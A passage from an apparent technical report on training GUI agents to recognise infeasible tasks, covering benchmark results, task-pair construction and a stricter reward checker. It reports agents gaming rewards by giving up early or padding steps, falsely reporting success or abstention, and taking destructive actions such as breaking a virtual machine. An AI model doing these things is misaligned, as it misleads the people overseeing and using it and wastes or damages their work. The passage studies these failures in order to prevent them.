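| UI-TARS-7B-DPO, untrained | 17.7% | 11.3% | 27.0 of 30 | 41% |
| Trained on generated tasks only | 18.2% | 14.7% | 17.3 of 30 | 26% |
| Trained on test tasks only | 18.2% | 14.4% | 18.3 of 30 | 27% |
| Trained on both | 20.2% | 15.8% | 21.0 of 30 | 28% |
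| Aguvis-7B, untrained | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.9 of 30 | 27% |
| Aguvis-7B, trained on both | 4.9% | 4.5% | 2.8 of 30 | 16% |

After training on generated tasks alone, UI-TARS completed about 11.5 more feasible tasks but missed about 9.7 more infeasible ones. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its overall score rose by only half a percentage point.

#### How reliable the derived counts are

Yang and colleagues round their percentages to one decimal place, which could shift the overall count by up to 0.18 tasks and the feasible count by up to 0.17. The infeasible count derived from them could therefore be off by up to 0.35 in either direction. Allowing for rounding alone, it is between 26.7 and 27.4 tasks for the untrained agent and between 20.6 and 21.3 for the fully trained one.

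Variation between test runs is a larger source of error. The scores are averages over four runs, and the untrained agent's overall score had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, or about four tasks. If results on feasible and infeasible tasks varied independently, the drop of six tasks would have a standard error of about 2.4 tasks. The drop is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. There is also only one reported training run for each model, so it is unclear how much the result would vary with another seed.

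In the same results, Yang and colleagues also estimate how many tasks each agent would pass on all four attempts. These estimates also suggest a fall. Subtracting as before gives about 18 infeasible tasks for the untrained agent and 11 for the fully trained one.

But a similar calculation for the untrained agent gives an impossible result. Its estimated chance of passing a task at least once in four attempts is 25.5% on the whole benchmark and 18.5% on the feasible subset, which implies that it passed 31.4 infeasible tasks. The benchmark has only 30, and rounding can't explain the excess. The derived counts may therefore be wrong by a task or more for some other reason, such as a difference in which tasks ran successfully.

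#### Why the agent declared less

Yang and colleagues noticed that the overall score improved less than the score on feasible tasks, and inferred that the agent had become worse at detecting infeasibility. They suggest that the model may not know enough about particular programs to tell that a feature is missing, and that the judge's mistakes may have made the agent overconfident. If the judge passes an attempt that only appears to have worked, training reinforces carrying on and reporting success, including on infeasible tasks.

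The judge's prompt is another possible cause, though the results don't clearly support this explanation. In the prompt that Yang and colleagues publish, the judge is told to decide whether the final screenshot shows a completed task, with no mention of FAIL or infeasibility. If the judge used only that prompt for OSWorld's infeasible tasks, it would usually have marked a correct declaration as a failure. Yet the second stage relied on the judge for its rewards on test tasks, and adding that stage after the first raised the derived count from about 17 to 21.

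The fall happened even though the training set included infeasible tasks, so rewarding declarations doesn't always make an agent declare more. This is consistent with the calculations in the previous section. An agent that already declares 90% of infeasible tasks can gain little more reward from them, and groups of 64 attempts leave fewer false declarations uncorrected than small groups do.

Aguvis-7B started at the other extreme, passing only about three infeasible tasks. It still passed about three after training, while its success on feasible tasks nearly doubled. This fits the idea that training has little to reinforce when an agent rarely issues FAIL, although other explanations are possible.

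#### What the run leaves unknown

None of these figures gives the false-declaration rate. UI-TARS failed 88.7% of its attempts at feasible tasks before training and 84.2% after. Any number of those failed attempts could have ended with FAIL, so the two percentages are only upper limits on the rate.

The untrained agent's 90% recall is little evidence that it can tell infeasible tasks from feasible ones, as two hypothetical agents show. The first ignores feasibility, issues FAIL at random on 88.7% of all tasks, and completes all the remaining feasible ones. On average, it would pass 11.3% of the feasible tasks and 26.6 of the infeasible ones, almost exactly the results for UI-TARS. This is an extreme case, because no agent of that generation completed everything it attempted.

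The second agent is more plausible. It tries every task, completes the 11.3% that it can, and declares all the others infeasible. It would score 18.5% overall, close to UI-TARS's 17.7%. But an agent that recognized infeasible tasks well and never made a false declaration could also have produced the published figures. Distinguishing these cases requires counting how many failed attempts at feasible tasks ended in FAIL.

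### The opposite error

Missed infeasibility is much better documented than false declarations. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) built ConflictGUI, a benchmark based on existing collections of phone screenshots and instructions. They used language models to rewrite feasible instructions so that each contained one conflict, and people checked the results. The conflict is either within the instruction, such as a request to click the delete button to save a file, or between the instruction and the screen, such as a request to click the red button when every visible button is blue. The agent sees one screen and must choose one action. If there is a conflict, it should terminate with a failure status.

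The ten agents tested averaged 74% success on feasible instructions and about 7% on conflicting ones. On more than 70% of the conflicting instructions, they chose the type of action that the original, feasible instruction required. Huang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the agent to check the instruction and the screen before acting:

| Agent | Feasible, usual prompt | Conflicting, usual prompt | Feasible, checking prompt | Conflicting, checking prompt |
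|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84.2% | 0.2% | 84.2% | 0.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.6% | 5.1% | 77.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 2.8% | 76.2% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 21.5% | 67.2% | 50.3% |
| OS-Atlas-Base | 60.0% | 3.3% | 54.4% | 7.2% |

The figures for conflicting instructions are averages over the two kinds of conflict. AgentCPM-GUI was the best of the ten agents on feasible instructions and the worst on conflicting ones, so being good at ordinary tasks did not make it good at stopping. The checking prompt greatly improved GPT-5's results on conflicting instructions without lowering its success on feasible ones. With the same prompt, OS-Atlas-Base gained about four points on conflicting instructions but lost almost six on feasible ones. Some of that loss may come from false declarations, but the success rates don't show how much, because wrong clicks also count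 as failures.

These conflicts are also easier to settle than many infeasible desktop tasks, because all the evidence is in the instruction or on the first screen, whereas an agent looking for Thunderbird's unified inbox, for example, has to explore. In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct 50 feasible tasks and 50 in which the conflict appeared only after several steps. The model handled 2% of the conflicts correctly with its usual prompt and 12% with the checking prompt.

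Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, found a similar tendency in agents working through whole tasks. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks in OSWorld's desktop environment. It measures "blind goal-directedness", which means pursuing the user's goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Nine models showed this behavior in an average of 80.8% of tasks, as scored by a language-model judge whose labels matched those of human reviewers 93.75% of the time.

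For the 30 tasks with contradictory or infeasible goals, the average was 87.4%. The lowest rate was 70.0%, for Claude Opus 4. One task asks for a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, which is disk space used as extra memory. Agents that failed through the graphical interface then tried disk commands in a terminal, and sometimes left the virtual machine unable to start. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, so the averages may not describe current agents.

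Shayegani and colleagues also criticize agents for taking several steps before noticing an obvious impossibility. In one case, an agent opened GIMP, loaded an image and selected the crop tool before noting that it couldn't crop to a negative size. The agent didn't need to search for anything to recognize this, but it would need to search if asked to use an unfamiliar menu option. A trainer therefore shouldn't set the same target for every task for the number of steps before a declaration.

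BLIND-ACT can't detect false declarations of infeasibility. It counts only unwanted pursuit of a goal, so an agent that immediately issued FAIL on all 90 tasks would presumably get a perfect score.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, avoid this problem by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. The agents use software tools instead of a graphical interface, and the reasons to abstain include missing information and high stakes as well as infeasibility.

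Across 17 models, agents were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but on only 59.1% of those where they should abstain. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

The headline results don't include a separate rate of over-abstention, the counterpart of false declarations, but they do set an upper limit on it. Agents failed an average of 19.4% of the tasks on which they should have acted, so their average rate of wrong abstention on those tasks can't be higher than that. The limit for Claude Opus 4.7 is 23.5%. The true rates could be much lower, since agents can also fail these tasks by attempting them badly.

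Liu and colleagues also separate what agents did from what they told the user. On tasks that called for abstention, in 17.8% of attempts the agent did not take the action but also did not clearly refuse or ask for clarification. In another 2.6%, the agent took a critical action and then claimed to have abstained, or gave an answer that the judge classified as abstaining. A GUI evaluation should also count stops without a declaration separately from infeasibility declarations, and check whether the agent changed anything before it issued FAIL.

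### How often training causes false declarations

A limited search found no GUI training report from 2025 or 2026 that gives a false-declaration rate or plots one during training. The reward rule implies that agents will make false declarations under some conditions, and Shi and colleagues report that agents often learn to give up early, but neither provides a rate.

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, measures a closely related error, false reports of success. Its agent ends a task by reporting success or failure. After reinforcement learning, the share of reported successes that a checker rejected fell by 11.2% on OSWorld, as the agent verified its work more often before stopping. The report's analysis of the agent's behavior gives no matching figure for failures reported on feasible tasks.

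The report also sorts the failures of another model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, on real phones. In 19.5% of them, the main problem was finding a deeply buried function, often because the model kept returning to a few shallow pages. Premature stopping appears only in a remaining category that covers 7.7% of failures. But because the categories describe causes, the 19.5% might well include cases where the agent searched a few pages and then wrongly declared the task impossible.

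Experiments without reinforcement learning show that making a model more likely to stop on every task can greatly reduce its success on feasible ones. Huang and colleagues built a system that alters a model's internal activations to make termination more likely, but only when it detects a conflict. When they removed the detector and applied the change to every input, success on feasible instructions fell from 70.8% to 46.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and from 76.8% to 29.2% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. They attribute the loss to indiscriminate refusal. A reward that made FAIL more likely on every task might have a similar effect, although training also gives the agent a chance to learn when stopping is wrong.

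Prompts can also have this effect. In the 2023 paper introducing WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, a hint about unachievable tasks led GPT-4 to reject many feasible ones.

Training teams could estimate the missing rate from logs they probably already keep. If any rollout in a group completes a task, the task is feasible, and every rollout in that group that ended in FAIL made a false declaration. This method would miss the tasks that no rollout completes, where the problem is likely to be worst, so a stronger model or a person would have to test those separately. If the rewards come from a judge, someone would also have to confirm the completions.

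## Choosing infeasible training tasks and their feasible counterparts

A developer training a GUI agent first has to decide whether to include infeasible tasks. An agent trained only on feasible tasks never earns a reward for issuing FAIL to declare a task infeasible, so it has little incentive to do so. But it also gets no practice at recognizing requests it can't fulfill.

### The case for and against including them

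The most direct evidence for including infeasible tasks is the *ZeroGUI* comparison described earlier. In the same experiment, Yang and colleagues also tried two other changes to their task generator:

| Training tasks | All test tasks | Feasible | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27.2% | 25.4% | 41.3% |
| No infeasible tasks | 24.0% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| No example tasks in the generator's prompt | 22.3% | 20.8% | 33.8% |
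| Generator writes one task at a time | 24.1% | 22.0% | 40.7% |

The agent trained without infeasible tasks did worst on the infeasible test tasks. The last two runs both did better and presumably kept the infeasible tasks in training, so the benefit of including them appeared in more than one run. The size of that benefit is uncertain because the test included only seven infeasible tasks.

In *OS-Helix*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a desktop agent without infeasible tasks. The agent can run code as well as click and type. One model explores a running desktop and proposes training tasks, and a second model writes the checker for each task. Because the method starts from goals that an agent can reach, it doesn't naturally produce infeasible tasks.

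*OS-Helix* lists as a limitation that its agent often continues with an infeasible task until it runs out of steps. About 10% of the tasks in OSWorld and in WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows, are infeasible, and excluding them raises average success by up to 3 to 5 percentage points.

We can use that gain to estimate roughly how often the agent passes infeasible tasks. The best *OS-Helix* model scored 66.4% on OSWorld. If 10% of the tasks were infeasible and removing them raised the score by 3 points, the model passed about 39% of the infeasible tasks. If removing them raised the score by 5 points, it passed about 21%. In either case, it passed around 70% of the feasible tasks.

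A developer who leaves infeasible tasks out of training can use a separate component to judge whether a task is feasible. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) describes a "Refusal Agent", built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, that judges whether an instruction is possible on the current screen. Its best version caught 78.0% of 54 infeasible instructions, compared with 38.9% for the strongest baseline. The researchers also tested it on 510 feasible instructions to measure how often it wrongly refused. But a component that sees only one screen can't determine whether a feature exists deeper in the menus.

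Including infeasible tasks makes sense if the developer can verify the feasibility labels and the agent already completes a fair share of feasible tasks. Otherwise, leaving them out at first is probably safer, because an agent that learns to give up early can miss the rare successes it would have learned from.

### Infeasible with which actions?

Whether a task is feasible depends on what the agent is allowed to do. *OS-Helix* distinguishes instructions that nobody could carry out from those that are impossible only through the graphical interface. An agent that can run code may complete the second kind, but a benchmark that expects FAIL will mark it wrong. The *OS-Helix* agent may therefore have completed some of the infeasible tasks it was marked as failing.

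This could affect many tasks. Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. An agent without a code tool may still be able to run these by opening a terminal window with the mouse. Epoch AI saw models download Python packages even when their setup included no tool for running code.

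A feasibility label should record the conditions under which it holds: the software version, the agent's permissions, the actions it may use, and any restriction in the instruction. If the developer later gives the agent a code tool, someone has to recheck every infeasible label.

*GUI vs. CLI* (2026), which compares agents that use the screen with agents that use commands, shows one way to remove this dependence. Its researchers rewrote each instruction to describe the desired outcome instead of the steps, dropped tasks whose outcome depended on one interface, and checked by hand that an agent could complete the rest either way. A developer could apply the same check to infeasible tasks and keep only those that are impossible by every route the agent has.

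### How wrong labels teach an agent to give up

The most harmful error is labeling a feasible task infeasible, as XLANG Lab did with the VS Code background task. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, three install the extension and five issue FAIL. Under the group-relative update, each FAIL gets an advantage of +0.77 and each completion gets −1.29, so training would make the successful approach less likely.

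Unclear scope often makes it ambiguous whether a task is feasible. XLANG Lab points out that downloading an image is feasible, while downloading it inside GIMP is not, and that some of its tasks didn't make clear which they meant. An agent that opened a browser and saved the image would have satisfied one reading of the instruction.

The restrictions the lab added to narrow such instructions can create a new problem in training. If "using only built-in features" appears mainly in infeasible tasks, an agent can learn to issue FAIL whenever it reads the phrase. The developer should put the restriction in feasible tasks too.

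The request to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where it is already unavailable needs a different fix, since both success and FAIL are reasonable answers. The *OS-Helix* pipeline would probably catch this task, because it runs the checker on the starting state before any agent acts and rejects the checker if the score isn't zero. A checker that tests whether Bluetooth is off would already pass on the starting state, so the pipeline would reject it. The developer can then rewrite the task or drop it.

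The opposite error is labeling an impossible task feasible, often because something in the environment is broken. XLANG Lab gives the example of speedtest.net, which removed the option to export results as CSV after the lab had written a task that used it. If all the rollouts in a group earn 0 on such a task, the group has no direct effect on training. But if there is a penalty per step, the rollouts that quit soonest score highest, so the update favors quitting.

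Broken tasks also change the balance between trying and giving up. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had language models generate 500 websites for training web agents. Only 48.6% of the tasks on the unrepaired sites were feasible. Some sites lacked a necessary button, for example, or had a form the agent couldn't reach.

With an infeasible share of 30%, the break-even success rate was 43%. But if only 48.6% of the other 70 tasks in every 100 work, the agent can complete at most 34, and trying earns more reward only if it completes more than 88% of those. An agent that is good at the working tasks could still earn more by declaring every task infeasible.

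Zhang and colleagues repaired their sites before training. For each task, a verifier searched for a sequence of actions, up to a fixed length, that satisfied the task's completion check. If it found none, a repair step added the missing buttons, fields or pages. Together with checks for other defects, this raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8%. When the researchers removed only the feasibility verifier, that share fell to 75.6%, and the trained agent's success rate fell from 58.7% to 38.5%.

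This experiment measured task success, not infeasibility declarations, so it shows that broken tasks harm learning but not that they teach agents to give up. The method is also less reliable for labeling tasks infeasible. Finding a sequence of actions that works proves a task is feasible, but a search that finds none may have stopped too soon.

It takes less work to discard tasks that the agent never completes. *OS-Helix* builds its reinforcement-learning set by running the partly trained agent on each task and keeping those of moderate difficulty. This removes most broken tasks, but it also removes the hardest feasible ones, where false declarations are most likely. As in testing, a stronger agent or a person can confirm which of the removed tasks are feasible and should be kept.

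### Making a task infeasible by removing something

Language models can easily write infeasible tasks, as GPT-4o did for *ZeroGUI*, but they may have too little information about a program to establish that a feature is missing. Yang and colleagues describe no check that their infeasible tasks were really impossible. The infeasible label is more reliable when a task is made by taking one that works and removing something it needs.

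*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* introduces a method of this kind, called FeasiGen, for agents that call software tools. Three language models attempt each task, and FeasiGen records which tools each successful run used. If *S<sub>j</sub>* is the set of tools in successful run *j*, the critical tools are those that appear in every set:

$$C = S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_k$$

FeasiGen then makes the tools in *C* unavailable and leaves the user's request unchanged. For instance, if every successful run of a shopping task called a payment tool, the new version has no payment tool. The researchers produced 1,036 infeasible versions from 2,327 tasks.

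Two annotators checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. Of the 15 errors, eight happened because another tool could do the same job. In one of these, FeasiGen removed a dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine. In two of the other errors, the user's request already contained the information that the missing tool would have looked up. The remaining five had no clear explanation. At this error rate, a training set with 1,000 infeasible tasks would include about 53 that an agent could complete but would get no reward for completing.

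An agent may also not need the tool because it remembers the answer. In 91 of 100 cases that the researchers examined after counting them as successes on infeasible tasks, the agent gave a final answer without using any required tool. They suspect that the models had seen the public benchmarks in training. Remembered answers are less of a problem when the task is to change something, such as a setting or a file, than when it is to find a fact.

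FeasiGen works only when the developer knows every tool the agent has. That isn't the case on a desktop with a terminal and an internet connection, so the developer has to block those routes or exclude them in the instruction.

For graphical interfaces, the method also needs to be changed to remove program functions. Successful runs may share clicks that have little to do with the task, such as clicks on the OK button, but reach the important function by different routes, such as a menu, a toolbar button or a keyboard shortcut. Looking only for shared clicks would then miss the function that all the runs used. A developer should record which program function each action triggered, find the functions common to all successful runs, and disable the one specific to the task along with every route to it.

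### A worked pair

The request for a unified inbox in Thunderbird can serve as an example. Thunderbird's source code is public, so a developer can build two modified versions of the program:

| | Feasible version | Infeasible version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Show the inboxes of all my accounts together, using one of Thunderbird's built-in folder views | The same |
| First screenshot | Main window with three accounts | The same |
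| Folder views in the menu | All, Unified, Unread, Favorite | All, Unread, Favorite, Recent |
| Function removed from the program | Recent view | Unified view |
| Correct ending | Switch to the Unified view and issue DONE | Look through the folder views and issue FAIL |

The feasible and infeasible versions of a task have the same wording and first screenshot, so the agent can't use either to tell whether the task is feasible. Both versions also look equally difficult, and their menus have the same number of entries. The developer removes a function from the program in each version so that the agent can't associate modified software with infeasible tasks.

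The phrase about built-in folder views rules out a saved search across several accounts, which Thunderbird users can create to get much the same result. If the instruction only asked for all mail in one place, a saved search would satisfy it, and the infeasible label would be wrong in the same way as the one on FeasiGen's dictionary task.

Before using the pair, the developer should replay a successful run in both versions. The run should finish in the feasible version and fail at the missing menu entry in the infeasible one. A strong agent and a person should then try to complete the infeasible version with a generous step limit. During training, it also helps to keep running the feasible version's checker on rollouts of the infeasible version. If a rollout passes, the agent may have found a route the developer missed, and someone should review the label.

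A training set that contained only missing menu entries would teach an agent little about other kinds of infeasibility. Other pairs can differ in whether the agent has permission to edit a file, an extension is present, or a list includes the requested value. In an example of the last kind from *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, the user asks for a black color theme that the app Tomoto doesn't offer. A feasible counterpart would add black to the list and remove another color.

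An agent can recognize some infeasible tasks from the instruction alone, such as cropping an image to a negative size. The feasible version of such a task, including some of those by Huang and colleagues, has to be worded differently, for example by asking for a width of 200 pixels instead of −200. A developer should keep these tasks in a separate group, because an immediate FAIL is correct for their infeasible versions but would be a guess in the Thunderbird pair.

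Modifying real software takes work. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) avoids running software by having an image generator edit one screenshot into the next, and produced 79,266 training steps this way. The same technique could draw a menu with and without an option. But there would be no program in which to check whether the task could be done another way, so these images suit early practice at reading menus better than training with a reward for FAIL.

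### Setting the infeasible share

Using one infeasible version for every feasible one would make half of the tasks infeasible, and attempting a task would then never earn more reward on average than declaring it infeasible. Adding unrelated feasible tasks lowers the overall infeasible share, but the agent may still recognize the paired instructions, and half of the tasks with those instructions remain infeasible. The developer therefore has to lower the infeasible share for each instruction.

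Rearranging the earlier break-even condition gives an upper limit on the infeasible share *f*, where *s* is the agent's success rate on the feasible versions:

$$f < \frac{s}{1+s}$$

| Success rate on feasible versions | Upper limit on infeasible share | Half the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| 25% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% |

Half the limit is a reasonable starting point, though it is a judgment rather than a measured optimum. Some margin is necessary because a group-relative update can favor FAIL even when trying yields a higher average reward, as in the earlier toy model.

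A developer could set the share in this way:

1. Run the untrained agent on the feasible versions, without the option to issue FAIL, and group the tasks by success rate.
2. Set the infeasible share separately for each group. If the agent almost never completes a group's feasible versions, leave out their infeasible counterparts until it improves.
3. Create several feasible versions for each infeasible one. For a 10% share, the agent should see nine feasible versions for each infeasible one. In the Thunderbird example, these could have different accounts, window sizes and missing views.
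4. After each round of training, recount the share among the tasks that still affect the update, since filtering can raise it.
5. Compare a few shares, such as 0%, 5%, 10% and 20%, in short runs with several seeds, and measure false declarations as well as correct ones.

The last step matters because Yang and colleagues only compared training with infeasible tasks to training without them. Their experiment doesn't show what share of infeasible tasks works best, or when adding more starts to do harm.

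### Checking for surface cues

Even carefully made pairs can contain accidental clues. The infeasible version may load more slowly, have a different version number in the title bar, or use files with newer dates. A developer can test for these by training a simple classifier on the information available at the start of each task, including the instruction, the first screenshot and the loading time. The classifier then has to pick the infeasible version in pairs it hasn't seen. With 100 pairs, guessing would usually give between 40 and 60 correct answers, so a score of 75 would mean that something in the starting information reveals which version is infeasible.

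Overall accuracy would be a poor measure here. If 10% of the tasks are infeasible, a classifier that labels every task feasible is right 90% of the time without having learned anything.

A second test is to compare how often the agent issues FAIL before it can see any difference between the two versions. In the Thunderbird pair, the versions look the same until the agent opens the list of folder views, so any FAIL before that point is a guess. If the agent issues FAIL that early in 30% of rollouts of the infeasible version and 5% of rollouts of the feasible one, it has probably found a clue that the developer overlooked. If the rate is 30% in both, no clue separates the versions, but the agent has learned to give up after reading the instruction.

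### Holding out pairs for testing

All versions of an instruction should go into the same split, either training or testing. Otherwise an agent could memorize FAIL as the answer to the infeasible Thunderbird task during training and repeat it on the feasible version during testing.

The developer should also hold out some whole applications. If an agent does well on new pairs in Thunderbird but declares feasible tasks infeasible in a program it hasn't trained on, it may have memorized Thunderbird's menus without learning to search. A hundred test pairs give a usable but rough estimate. If the agent falsely declares 20 of the 100 feasible versions infeasible, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%.

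A last group of test tasks should use unmodified software. Training on altered programs could teach an agent that familiar features are often missing, so it might stop looking for features that exist. Hard feasible tasks in ordinary Thunderbird, GIMP and VS Code would reveal that error. Requests for features those programs lack would test whether the agent can recognize infeasible tasks that weren't created by removing a feature.

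## What a programmatic checker can demand before it accepts a declaration

OSWorld's checker for infeasible tasks checks only the agent's last action, so a FAIL on the first step earns the same reward as a FAIL after a proper search. A trainer who wants agents to search before giving up needs a stricter checker. Several extra conditions could help, but they all still need testing in a training run.

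### Conditions on the attempt

The simplest requirement to add is a minimum number of steps. It would reject a FAIL on step one, but an agent could satisfy it by waiting or by scrolling up and down until the count was high enough. Such padding would show up as a cluster of declarations exactly at the minimum. No single minimum suits every task, since some impossible requests need no search.

The right minimum number of turns can also change during training. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on automatically generated computer tasks, and the agents learned to pack several actions into one turn. Their trajectories became 33–45% shorter with no loss of performance. A search that took ten turns before training might then take six, and a fixed minimum of eight would reject it.

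A better condition is that the agent visited the screens where the missing feature would be. This rejects a FAIL declared immediately or after long wandering in the wrong part of the program. But the developer has to list every reasonable place to look, or the checker will reject valid searches. For instance, finding nothing with the search box on VS Code's settings page may be better evidence that a feature is missing than opening a dozen menus.

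Recordings of real use could help with the list. *PhoneWorld* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) built mock versions of 34 Android apps from such recordings, sorted each app's screenshots into about 25 to 30 types of page, and counted how often users moved from one type to another. A developer could use this map to find the pages where people would look for a feature, though the map might leave out pages that people rarely open.

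If the checker requires only that the agent open the right screen, the agent could open it and ignore it. It might not even see the screen. In Wang and colleagues' setup, the computer carries out all the actions in a turn before it returns the next screenshot, so an agent could open and close a menu in one turn without receiving an image of it. The checker should therefore count a screen only if it appears in a screenshot that the agent received.

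The checker can also require a reason. OSWorld's FAIL action doesn't include one, so the developer would have to extend it to take a cause from a short list, such as a missing option, a missing permission or a contradictory instruction. The checker would compare the agent's answer with the cause the developer recorded when making the task. This would catch an agent that gives up on the Thunderbird task and blames a missing permission. However, an agent can often guess the cause from the instruction. If most infeasible tasks involve missing options, it can also give that cause every time and usually be right.

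A detail that appears only on the relevant screen is harder to guess. In the Thunderbird task, the checker could require the agent to report which folder views the program does offer. The developer should vary these entries between copies of the task, or the agent may memorize them. A correct list shows that the agent had the information it needed, but doesn't prove that it drew the right conclusion.

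Finally, the checker can require that the attempt left the user's data unchanged. This would catch damage like that done by the agents that tried to create an impossible swap partition and left a virtual machine unable to start. To detect changes, Wang and colleagues' mock websites each keep a copy of their initial data and list every field that now differs from it. They ignore fields such as the time of the last viewing, which change when an agent merely looks at something.

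If an unchanged state were the only extra condition, it would favor an immediate FAIL, because an agent that explores might change something. An agent could also pass by making a harmful change and then reversing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checkers, which read only the final state, can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that ends in the same state.

A checker for infeasibility declarations should compare the files before it saves anything. One spreadsheet checker presses Ctrl+S before it reads the file, so that the agent's unsaved work counts. On an infeasible task, this would change the user's file by saving any edits the agent had tried and abandoned.

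### Looking for a counterexample

All of these conditions assume that the task really is infeasible, which a counterexample test checks. The developer runs the task's completion checker on every rollout and has a stronger agent attempt the task with the same software and permissions. If any attempt completes the task without breaking its restrictions, declarations on that task lose their credit.

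One valid completion proves that a task is feasible, but repeated failures can't prove that it is infeasible. If eight independent attempts all fail, the agent's true success rate could still be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level. After 64 failures, it could still be as high as 4.6%. Even a true rate of zero would show only that this agent can't do the task. Attempts by one model also tend to share blind spots, so an agent that misses a menu in one attempt might miss it in all of them.

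Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt their generated tasks and discarded those it never solved, which they call "plausibly unsolvable". The model's failure is a sensible reason to leave a task out of training, but too weak to justify labeling it infeasible. A developer who labeled the discarded tasks infeasible would reward agents for giving up on any that were hard but possible.

The strongest evidence that a task is infeasible therefore comes from how the developer built it, for example by removing a necessary function from a task that worked. *PhoneWorld* builds its tasks from records of the items and operations in each mock app, so everything a task requires exists. A developer could also use such records to create an infeasible task, by requesting an operation that they lack.

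A mock app may lack features that the real app has. When Liu and colleagues compared four of their mock apps with the originals, the mock apps' pages covered 97.7% of real page visits, but their functional coverage was only 73.0%. An agent trained on requests for the missing features could learn to declare features missing even when the real app has them.

Even a carefully built task can have a workaround, so the counterexample test is still useful. If some rollouts find one, rewarding FAIL would teach the agent to avoid it, as with the mislabeled VS Code task. Once a reviewer confirms the workaround and relabels the task as feasible, the developer has to reward the rollouts that completed the task as well as withdraw credit from those that declared it infeasible. Otherwise every reward in the group is 0 and the group has no effect on training.

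The reviewer is necessary because completion checkers make mistakes. A checker that wrongly passes 2% of attempts will produce a false counterexample in about 15% of groups of eight attempts and 73% of groups of 64. It is safer to leave a flagged group out of the update until someone has reviewed it.

Agents can also defeat the test by never trying. If all eight rollouts issue FAIL on the first step, none of them can produce a counterexample. The stronger agent's attempts help, and the developer can also run a few extra attempts with FAIL disabled and use them only to test the label.

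### A worked checker

The infeasible Thunderbird task shows how these conditions fit together. The developer stores the following record with the task:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Show the inboxes of all my accounts together, using one of Thunderbird's built-in folder views |
| Required screen | The list of folder views, opened by any route |
| Accepted causes | Missing option; missing feature |
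| Entries on that screen | All, Unread, Favorite, Recent |
| Protected data | Accounts, folders, messages, filters, saved searches |
| Ignored changes | Window size, time of last viewing |

The record lists two acceptable causes because both describe the situation correctly. To detect the visit, the developer adds a line to the modified program that logs each time the list opens or closes. The checker then compares those times with the timestamps of the agent's screenshots.

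In pseudocode, the checker looks like this:

```
function score_declaration(task, run):
    if run.last_action is not FAIL:
        return 0
    if no screenshot in run shows task.required_screen:
        return 0
    if run.stated_cause is not in task.accepted_causes:
        return 0
    if run.reported_entries differ from task.entries:
        return 0
    if task.protected_data changed during run,
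       apart from task.ignored_changes:
        return 0
    return 1

function score_group(task, runs):
    if completion_check passes for any run:
        send task to a reviewer
        leave this group out of the update
    else:
        give each run the reward score_declaration(task, run)
```

This code runs only on the infeasible version of the task. The ordinary completion checker scores the feasible version.

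Three example trajectories all end in FAIL. In the first, the agent issues FAIL immediately, gives "missing option" as the cause, and lists the folder views it remembers from the standard program. In the second, it closes a pop-up, opens the folder menu, opens the list of views, closes the menu, and issues FAIL on step 5, listing the correct entries. In the third, it closes the pop-up, scrolls through the account settings, opens the calendar and the address book, and issues FAIL on step 12, again listing the views from memory.

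| Condition | Immediate FAIL | Searched FAIL | Aimless clicking, then FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last action is FAIL | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| At least five steps (not in the checker) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Received a screenshot of the folder views | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Accepted cause | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Correct entries | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Protected data unchanged | Pass | Pass | Pass |
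| **Reward under OSWorld's rule** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward under this checker** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The aimless trajectory would have passed the five-step minimum, the requirement to state a cause, and the check for unchanged data. Only the two conditions tied to the relevant screen distinguish it from a proper search.

The checker also makes longer exploration worthwhile. In the earlier example, with 30% of tasks infeasible and a 10% success rate on the rest, a penalty of 0.01 per step made exploring worse than an immediate FAIL after 7 extra steps. If every infeasible task has a checker like this one, an immediate FAIL earns no reward, so exploring is better for up to 37 extra steps, provided that the agent's searches meet the checker's conditions.

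This should reduce false declarations mainly where the agent gives up because it hasn't found something. In the feasible version of the Thunderbird task, an agent that has learned to open the list of views will find the Unified view there. The checker would help less with a long spreadsheet task in which the agent knows which function to use but keeps making mistakes. A false declaration on that task still earns 0, the same as an honest failure.

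A stricter checker also makes rewards rarer. If an agent always issues FAIL on the first step, every rollout of an infeasible task now gets a reward of 0, so the update has nothing to reinforce. The trainer may first have to fine-tune the agent on examples of declarations made after a proper search.

### How environment builders test their checkers

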